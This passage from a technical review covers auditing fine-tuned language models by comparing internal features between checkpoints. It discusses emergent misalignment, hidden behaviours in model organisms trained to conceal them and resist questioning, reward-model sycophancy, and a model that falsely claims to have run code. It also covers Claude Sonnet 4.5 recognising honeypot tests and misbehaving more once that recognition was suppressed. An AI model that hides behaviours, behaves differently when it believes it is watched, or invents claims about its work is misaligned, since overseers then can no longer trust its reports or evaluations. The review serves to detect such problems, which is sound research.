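A frozen dictionary measures only $z_i^F - z_i^B$. A latent for chat formatting could become ten times as active without affecting the behaviour if $s_i^F$ is close to zero. By contrast, the activation of the automatic-tests feature from the first section stays the same, and the whole change is in the second term. A latent can also be necessary for the behaviour without contributing to the difference. A model that writes insecure code presumably needs a latent for coding requests, and removing that latent would stop the behaviour even if fine-tuning had changed neither $z_i$ nor $s_i$.

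*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, from September 2026, compares how much each layer changed with its causal importance. It covers GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets per task. It measures change mainly by how far each layer's attention patterns moved. To measure importance, the researchers corrupted the input, for example by masking the word "tedious" in a film review. They then estimated how much the correct answer's lead would shrink if a single connection between two components carried the corrupted signal, and added up the scores of the 400 most important connections by layer.

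The layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. The paper calls change and importance "only weakly correlated" but gives no coefficient or count of disagreements for this comparison. The comparison is also uneven, because the change measure covers only attention, while many of the important connections involve MLPs. The importance scores are only moderately selective. Corrupting the top 400 connections cut performance by 79–86%, but corrupting 400 random ones cut it by 44–67%. Experiments on single latents give clearer evidence.

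### Four tests

The auditor can begin by ablating, or removing, the latent in the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour weakens, it depends on the latent, at least on the prompts tested. If the behaviour doesn't change, the latent may be irrelevant, or the model may be able to produce the behaviour without it.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found such a case in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They identified 122 attention heads that represent which step of a program the model will write next. When they hid the description of that step from all the other heads in the upper layers, the model could usually still write the step, so the 122 heads were nearly sufficient. But hiding the description from only those 122 heads also did little harm. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers hid it from 250 heads. An auditor should therefore ablate groups of similar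 latents as well as single ones.

Next, the auditor steers the fine-tuned model with the latent's direction at several strengths $\alpha$. If the behaviour strengthens steadily with $\alpha$, later layers respond to the direction. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ is weaker evidence than ablation that the behaviour depends on the latent, because it can push activations to values the model never produces on its own. *PRISM* (2026) tests a direction that supposedly made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests only because the model was being monitored. Ablating that direction did not lower compliance, and steering with a control direction learned only from refusals changed compliance at least as much as steering with the tested direction.

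The auditor then adds the same direction to the base model. If this produces the behaviour, the base model's later layers could already turn the direction into that behaviour, so fine-tuning probably switched on an existing feature. The inference is safer when the direction comes from a dictionary trained only on the base model, because a base model can also respond to a direction it never used. For example, one of Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder latents made a base model endorse a false baking temperature that came from the fine-tuning documents and that the base model had presumably never learned.

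If steering doesn't change the base model's behaviour, fine-tuning may have changed the later layers, or the behaviour may require several features at once. The steering code could also be broken, so *PRISM* requires a positive control, such as showing that the same code can change refusals using a known refusal direction.

Finally, the auditor repeats everything with control directions. A random vector of the same length is the usual choice, but it may disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, since it points away from the directions that activations normally take. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of suppressing personal information, adds a control from the same dictionary. For a latent $f$ under test, it picks 20 other live latents $g$ and applies

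$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\|z_{f,t}\,d_f\|\,\frac{d_g}{\|d_g\|}$$

at each token $t$. The intervention has the same size on the same tokens, and only the direction differs. An auditor should choose some of the control latents from those that fine-tuning left unchanged, to check whether having changed makes a latent any more likely to matter.

Controls are especially important when the intervention removes a behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random latent reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Someone who had picked that latent because it changed in fine-tuning might have mistaken it for a refusal feature.

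If the controls have little effect and the positive control works, the results support these conclusions:

| Ablation weakens the behaviour in the fine-tuned model | Steering produces it in the base model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning switched on an existing feature, and the behaviour depends on it |
| Yes | No | The behaviour depends on the feature and on something else that fine-tuning changed |
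| No | Yes | The feature can cause the behaviour, but the fine-tuned model has other routes to it |
| No | No | The feature's change is probably a by-product |

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), used model diffing to look for the cause.

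"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. It then ran the frozen SAE on the model before and after fine-tuning, with 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. It ranked latents by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. For the latents most effective at producing misaligned answers, it adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents, which ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation, so the nine latents with the largest increases were not among them.

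The latent ranked 10th, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, was the most effective. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that involve playing a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The dictionary came from pretraining text and steering worked before fine-tuning, which is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened something GPT-4o already had.

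The toxic persona latent explains only part of the changed behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

The latent also became substantially more active before the behaviour appeared, when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A latent that can cause a behaviour may therefore change without causing it, perhaps because the change is too small.

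A small amount of further training reversed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained the model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs, this time using secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and these came from one ambiguous case. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) After the same amount of training on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health data seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without undoing what the model had learned about code.

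This was a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that triggered it, and studied a short period of fine-tuning.

### Follow-ups on open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, to exclude changes caused by the topic alone. From the latents that changed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. Steering with 25 of these (20%) made the well-behaved models misaligned. Steering with the most effective latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after misaligned fine-tuning.

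The size of a latent's change did not predict how well steering with it worked, but its description did. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the same pool of most-changed latents. At the best strength for each latent, misalignment averaged 0.06–0.20% for the random latents, compared with 2.2–4.6% for those chosen by description. Choosing latents by description therefore improved a lot on using the ranking alone. But because the random latents came from the most-changed pool too, this comparison can't show whether the ranking itself helped.

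Subtracting latents that caused misalignment didn't always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the most effective ones failed to realign the misaligned models across all three fields tested. Strengthening a Gemma 2 latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%, but a lack of polite hedging probably didn't cause the misalignment. Reducing misalignment by steering a latent is therefore weak evidence that a change in that latent caused it.

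Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran both removal and addition tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without an SAE. Nadaf had the model read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing them as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which were fixed before any fine-tuning.

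| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% | n/a |
| Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add them to the model before fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none |

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment, with an interval of 17–52%. An auditor who had run only this test might have concluded that the directions played a minor part, although misalignment didn't develop without them. Ablation after training may also simply be a weaker intervention.

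Nadaf's prevention result has an important weakness. The model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data when the directions were removed, so the intervention may have stopped it from representing any reckless adviser. The random directions used for comparison matched the removed ones in number but not in how much of the activation they carried.

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning does more than strengthen one bad persona. They asked models to answer moral questionnaires in the roles of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent, although secure code caused most of that effect too. In Qwen3-235B, activations for different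 roles varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training. Looking only for a newly active persona latent would miss this broader loss of variety.

The measured rates also depend on how the answers are judged. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same responses with different judge models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned. Small effects will be impossible to interpret unless the auditor uses the same judge for all tests and includes a harmless fine-tune.

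### Whether the effect carries over to another dictionary

Ablating a direction changes the model's behaviour regardless of which dictionary it came from. But to claim that the model has a particular feature and depends on it, an auditor should find a latent with the same effect in a separately trained dictionary.

In Li's ablation tests on image models, described earlier, only 12% of matched pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 41% at layer 11 with dictionaries of the same size, so the layer seems to matter. The layer 11 figures come from the setting Li used to develop the test.

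A change at layer 6 passes through six more layers before the output, while one at layer 11 passes through one, so small differences at layer 6 can grow more. But the dictionaries also matched less well at layer 6, where 20% of pairs had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, compared with 51% at layer 11. Among those close matches, 59% passed at layer 6 and 80% at layer 11, so much of the gap comes from the matching.

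At layer 6, only 50 of 640 latents passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries. In the best setting, layer 11 with half as many latents per dictionary, 368 of 640 passed. Nobody has yet shown how these figures compare with those for language models. Until then, an auditor who finds an important latent should repeat the ablation with its match in at least one other dictionary of the fine-tuned model.

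### From a feature to a goal

Suppose the flattery latent passes every test. It became more active during fine-tuning, removing it reduces praise for bad work, and adding it to the base model produces such praise. The model might now have the goal of winning approval, have a complimentary style, or be playing a flatterer.

These explanations predict different behaviour when flattery would fail. Suppose the user mentions in passing that they give their highest ratings to blunt reviewers:

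| What the latent represents | Effect of adding it on ordinary prompts | Response to the user who rewards bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| A topic: praise and reviews | more mentions of ratings and praise | no consistent change |
| A style: complimentary wording | warmer wording, same verdict | still warm |
| A persona: an eager flatterer | praise, along with the character's other traits | probably still praise |
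| A goal: winning approval | whatever the user is likely to approve of | blunt criticism |

The prompt should reveal the user's preference only indirectly, because a model that merely follows instructions would also be blunt if the user asked it to be. The auditor should then ablate the latent and test several kinds of work to see whether the model stops adapting to what the user likes.

A persona can have goals, so the last two rows may overlap. If a model plays a manipulative character in nearly every conversation, and that character adapts its methods to gain influence, the model has a changed goal in the sense used here. A persona that appears only when a prompt invites role-play is less worrying. Tests can easily confuse role-play with intent. Gupta and colleagues show that detectors trained to recognise deception from a model's activations often fired when the model was openly sarcastic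 or translating somebody else's lie. An auditor should therefore test a suspected goal latent on similar harmless prompts.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose three requirements for an internal state to count as a goal. It must be present before the action, lead the model to use different means in different environments, and last while the model acts. The output of the 122 heads largely met these requirements for steps in a program. Three tokens before the model began writing a step, a description generated from this output matched the step over 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time, counting partial successes. The state also remained recognisable as the model wrote the step, though less so towards the end.

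These were short-term goals spelled out in the prompt, and the model seems to have kept them by repeatedly attending to that text. A goal learned in fine-tuning would have no such text, so it might look different inside the model. Copying a state from one environment to another is still a useful test. If an approval-seeking state taken from a conversation about essays made the model hide a failing test in a coding task, the result would be hard to explain as a change of style.

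Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moves through a grid towards a target. They varied the obstacles and compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. They also decoded a rough map from its activations, including the target's location, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Moving the target in the agent's internal map, while leaving the real grid unchanged, would test whether the agent uses the map to choose its moves.

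By these standards, the evidence on emergent misalignment supports a changed persona much better than a changed goal. Vetter and colleagues note that most of the latents that cause misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control. But they measured the models' written answers to eight open-ended questions, and a model can write that it wants to rule the world without acting on it. Stronger evidence would come from tasks that each require different steps to gain control, and in which stating that aim would make the model fail.

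## Use in auditing post-trained models

Comparing features is worth an auditor's time only if it finds something that methods requiring less work miss, or changes how the auditor interprets their results. Developers' own audits offer some evidence of whether it does, but nobody knows for certain what an audit of a real model should find. This is known for model organisms, because they are trained to have specific hidden behaviours, though these may be easier to find than those in real models.

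### How Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 safety report, describes how researchers compared snapshots of the model from post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then ran the frozen SAE on an early snapshot and on the final model, and ranked its latents by how much their average activation had risen.

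Anthropic made this comparison separately for several sets of prompts, including honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the ten largest increases included latents for machine-generated text, AI safety discussions, fake or suspicious content, and fictional content. The model seemed to increasingly represent these scenarios as artificial. In another set of honeypots, the fake-content latent rose more than any other. Anthropic measured activations in that set only on the prompts, so the increase could not have been a response to the model's own remark that the situation looked like a test.

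The latents hardly changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mainly for chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". The lists for honeypots also contained latents for computer code and document layout, and the researchers picked out the four they found most relevant. They did not use a harmless fine-tune as a control.

The researchers then checked whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers suppressed 14 directions in its activations. Four were the latents from the comparison, six were other latents, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Suppressing any of them made remarks about testing less common, and suppressing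 some raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random latents equally strongly left the rate of misbehaviour at zero.

The ten random latents produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 answers, 100 for each latent, so general disruption is unlikely to explain a rate of eight or nine in 100. But the random latents matched the strength of the other latents and not of the four contrast directions, so they are a weaker control for those directions. The effect also depended on the prompts. It appeared in one or a few answers out of 50 in scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none in scenarios about financial crime.

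In longer automated audits, suppressing the fake-content latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Mostly, the model went along with harmful instructions instead of pursuing aims of its own. Without steering, however, the four latents only weakly predicted which of an earlier snapshot's answers would be misaligned.

Anthropic already knew from the model's outputs that it mentioned tests more often as training went on. The comparison added evidence that the model recognised tests before writing anything, and supplied directions for testing whether this recognition affected its behaviour. Some of the model's good behaviour apparently did depend on recognising the test, which changed how to interpret the rest of the audit. The comparison did not uncover a behaviour that nobody had suspected.

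Anthropic also found the increase with a method that needs no dictionary. A model's logits are the scores it gives to every possible next token before they become probabilities. Logit difference amplification exaggerates how they have changed since an earlier model:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model remarked on tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer.

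### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe a wider range of tools. In February, Anthropic listed SAE latents among the methods it had tried on Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking helped monitor transcripts during post-training.

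Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written explanation. An agent with this tool read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the model's internal state didn't match what it wrote. In one transcript, the model said that a game-playing program had won "in my runs", although the model had not run anything. The explanations of its activations described the claim as invented.

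That card's section on model internals describes no comparison of features between checkpoints. Reading one transcript at a time avoids the need to match features, but it can explain only behaviour that somebody has already found or triggered. Model diffing was meant to remove that limitation, but the Sonnet 4.5 comparison did so only in part, since its most interesting results came from honeypots.

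The newer tools can still compare models by a summary score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites such scores from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card has almost no information on how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were a rough attempt to measure this.

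### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular context.

Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers implanted it with either 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate good answers or by also penalising answers that confessed, which worked better.

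An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool had 896 runs:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with many automatically written inputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and making the model write the user's messages, with many inputs | 53.2% |
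| Chat and writing the start of the model's answer, with many inputs | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three methods, with the agent writing its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to activations. Their advantage was mostly on models trained on documents. On models trained with conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse.

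SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Taken together, the five tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models penalised for confessing.

SAEs did help with one model, which had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. If the SAE had made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur a little under 1% of the time. Such a gap is unsurprising as the best result from 56 models, although the latents did fit the behaviour. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the automated prompting tools succeeded in 15 each.

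Relevant latents didn't always help the agents. One model had learned to write programs that print the expected test results, much like the automatic-tests example in the first section. The SAE found latents for the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have used those latents to find it.

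AuditBench is only indirect evidence about feature comparison, because none of its tools uses the original Llama model. The SAE tool showed the 50 most active latents at each token, whether or not fine-tuning had changed them, with a filter to remove incoherent sets. Many of those latents would presumably be just as active in the original model. Subtracting the original model's activity would remove them from the list and might have made the evidence much easier to use.

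A comparison would not have fixed the choice of prompts, though. The SAE readings came from 50 general prompts, which are unlikely to trigger a behaviour that appears only in a specific context. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages helped in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

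### The Activation Difference Lens

The original model is available to the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary and no trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and computed the average difference between their activations at the middle layer:

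$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^F_{n,j} - h^B_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $n$ indexes the texts and $j$ is the token's position, from the first to the fifth. Differences specific to one text mostly cancel, leaving whatever fine-tuning adds to every text. CKA would miss this constant shift.

To interpret the shift, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name what a vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, this produced words like "culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking. They also used the shift to steer the fine-tuned model, which then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a baking manual.

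They tested the Lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms were of the same four kinds as Delta-Crosscoder's: 20 with false facts, six broadly misaligned, six with a secret word and one that liked cats. A GPT-5 agent that had the Lens's results and could also question both models was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. If those ratios compare success rates, the chat-only agents could have found the details at most about 3% of the time, so the second ratio partly reflects their poor performance.

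Minder and Dumas's group suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a constant push towards that subject helps on all of them. When they removed the shift, the model got worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the shift, though in some cases the model learned the intended behaviour less well.

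The Lens works because fine-tuning changed how these model organisms process almost any text. Fine-tuning may not cause such a widespread change when it teaches a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, or when it uses the broad mixture of tasks found in real post-training.

### Diff Mining as the baseline

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use even less information. Their method, from August 2026, compares only the two models' logits. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary and each context $x$, it computes

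$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_F^v(x) - \ell_B^v(x).$$

The method lists the $K$ tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning in each context, counts how often each token appears on these lists, and reports the most frequent ones. The contexts can be random web text, because a model trained on false facts about cakes may give "cake" a higher score even where the word would be absurd and the model would never write it.

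A second version groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one group was about baking and another was mostly about coding. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. An auditor who saw only that group could easily mistake a formatting artifact for a learned behaviour.

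Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Lens while diluting the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much pretraining text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its results identified the fine-tuning more accurately. On models with injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, but somebody would still have to work out the biases from those tokens.

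The method can miss rare behaviours. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, $K$ is 100, and the auditor uses 30,000 contexts. If the lists were otherwise random, a token unaffected by fine-tuning would appear about 20 times. If fine-tuning put "cake" on one list in ten, it would appear 3,000 times. But if a backdoor raised a token's score only after a trigger that occurs in one context in 10,000, that token would gain about three appearances, too few to notice.

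Feature methods should have to beat the Diff Mining baseline, because it takes far less work than training dictionaries. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Lens but not with SAEs or crosscoders, so their results don't show whether those methods would do better. But Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the Lens on most model organisms, so there is little reason to expect it to beat Diff Mining on diluted data.

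Features may still be useful when another method finds a behaviour first. A list of boosted tokens doesn't show which inputs activate the behaviour, whether the base model already had the feature, or what would happen if the feature were removed. An auditor could start with Diff Mining, then use a feature dictionary to investigate the most suspicious tokens.

### One organism at three stages

Saved checkpoints can also show when a change occurred. In a post on LessWrong, an independent researcher followed four SAE latents through the training of a model organism for reward-model sycophancy. This organism exploits supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and hides that it does so. Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, used 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing the behaviour and the other confessing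 it. The table gives each latent's average activation on concealing answers minus its average on confessing ones:

| Latent | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent in the base model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
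| 57634, no clear label | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection latents distinguished the answers only after the model had learned to resist questioning. Hoffend concludes that the model learned to deflect in this last stage, not when it learned to exploit the biases. Because latent 57634 reversed, a monitor that treated its high activity as a sign of concealment would have been wrong at the first two stages.

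This is weak evidence about the organism as a whole. Hoffend had picked the four latents from 43 that separated the two kinds of answer in the organism, presumably in its final form, and that selection favours latents that look strongest at the last stage. The analysis averaged activations over each answer before applying the SAE, which can blur latents that are active on only a few tokens. It also included no steering or ablation.

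The post also tests whether the model follows stated preferences more readily when they come from reward models than from other readers. Compliance was 80.0% for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. But there were five preferences, and crude scoring rules would give exactly 80% if they counted four as always met and one as never met. Without a control that states no preference, the similarity shows little about the model's aims.

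### Whether model organisms are too easy

Minder and Dumas's group conclude from their method's success that if narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace on almost any text, model organisms made this way are poor stand-ins for models whose behaviour emerges from broad post-training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this limitation may apply to AuditBench. It also applies to much of the evidence for crosscoders and difference SAEs, because Delta-Crosscoder's organisms and Kumar's backdoor were narrow fine-tunes.

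One reply is to make the model organisms more realistic. Diluting the fine-tuning data with ordinary text weakens the trace. Diff Mining still works at the dilutions Kocher and colleagues tried, but two parts ordinary text to one part false facts is a large share of false facts. AuditBench adds variety by including different kinds of models. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind and 22.2% on the hardest, so testing a tool only on the easiest kind would have made it look much better than it was.

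Some open models also have hidden behaviours that nobody deliberately implanted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied two of them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Gemma 3 27B writes as if distressed after several rounds of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it couldn't have.

Their method fine-tunes a small random share of a model's trainable parameters on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, it should start to show the behaviour more readily. They divide the model's score for the behaviour after this training by its score after training all the parameters. With 5% of the parameters trained, Qwen's ratio was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. A large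 search for prompts had not found the last two behaviours in Qwen.

The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not its trigger. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The two cases may be more valuable for testing feature comparison. Google has released Gemma 3's base model, so researchers could use prompts that don't bring out distress and check whether the latents that changed most include one for it.

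Real post-training is also harder to audit because many of the changes it makes are harmless. An organism trained on cakes differs from its base model mainly in ways related to cakes, but a commercial assistant also differs in its formatting, refusals, coding style and much else. An auditor would have to pick out a dangerous change from among all of these. A fair test would therefore include a hidden behaviour in a full post-training run and compare the resulting model with one from an otherwise identical run without it.

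### What an auditor needs

The auditor needs a suitable earlier checkpoint. Developers keep these, but outsiders often have only the final model, and sometimes only a chat interface. Diff Mining can work without access to the weights if the developer provides logits from both models, but the models must share a tokenizer, the rule that divides text into tokens.

Both models must process the same texts. The auditor has to decide whether to include the chat template, because a base model may never have seen it. Leaving it out could cause the audit to miss behaviours that appear only in chat, while including it could fill the list of changes with formatting differences, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

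Some of the texts should trigger the behaviour. If a trigger occurs in one document in 100,000, 10,000 random documents have only a 9.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The developer's fine-tuning data is a much better source if the behaviour came from that data. Honeypots and automatically written prompts are the next best.

These methods need very different amounts of computation. The Lens uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 token positions per model. The Gemma crosscoders described earlier were trained on 100 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, storing activations for 100 million tokens at two bytes per number takes about 1.6 terabytes per layer per checkpoint. The control design from the section on random starts requires five dictionaries for each of three checkpoints,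 so a full study of one layer involves training 15 dictionaries.

### What a clean comparison leaves open

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The auditor's method would find it a third of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour is there is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.9} \approx 6.9\%.$$

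A method that would find it 90% of the time would bring this down to 1.1%. How reassuring a clean result is therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for feature comparison on realistically post-trained models.

The rate is probably low for rare behaviours because of problems already described, such as missing triggers and new directions left in the reconstruction error. In its comparison, Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed in Sonnet 4.5, but it warns in the model's card that this doesn't rule deception out.

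Even a perfect comparison would miss a problem that both models share. If somebody planted a backdoor in the pretraining data, both the base model and the fine-tuned model would have it, so it would not appear in the difference between them. The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. Anthropic compared the final Sonnet 4.5 with an early snapshot from post-training, so anything the model had learned by then would appear only if it later grew stronger or weaker. Anthropic suspects that the ability to recognise tests was already present near the start of post-training.

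An auditor should therefore test the base model as well, with the same honeypots and automated questioning. Comparing it with another developer's model, as the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder did with Llama and Qwen, may also help. This comparison would not reveal problems common to both models, such as habits learned from the same web pages.

### What an auditor should report

A reader can't judge a list of changed latents without knowing how the auditor produced it. A report should include:

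- The two checkpoints, the training that took place between them, and any known problems in the earlier one.
- The texts, how many tokens they contain, whether they use the chat template, and whether they include fine-tuning data or likely triggers.
- The layers examined and the reason for choosing them.
- The type and size of the dictionaries, how sparse they are, how many random starts the auditor used, and how much of the difference between the models they fail to reconstruct.
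- The matching rule and its threshold, with the number of latents it flags when the model hasn't changed and when fine-tuning was harmless.
- How many flagged latents somebody actually read, how they chose and labelled them, and which ones they dismissed.
- The effects of ablation and steering, with the strength used, the results for control directions, and the uncertainty.
- What ordinary questioning, the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining found on the same two models, so that readers can see what the features added.
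- How often the whole procedure finds a known behaviour of similar rarity, implanted in a copy of the model by someone who doesn't tell the auditor what it is.
- The behaviours and contexts that the audit did not cover. If it found nothing, the conclusion should be limited to the texts, layers and kinds of change it could have detected.
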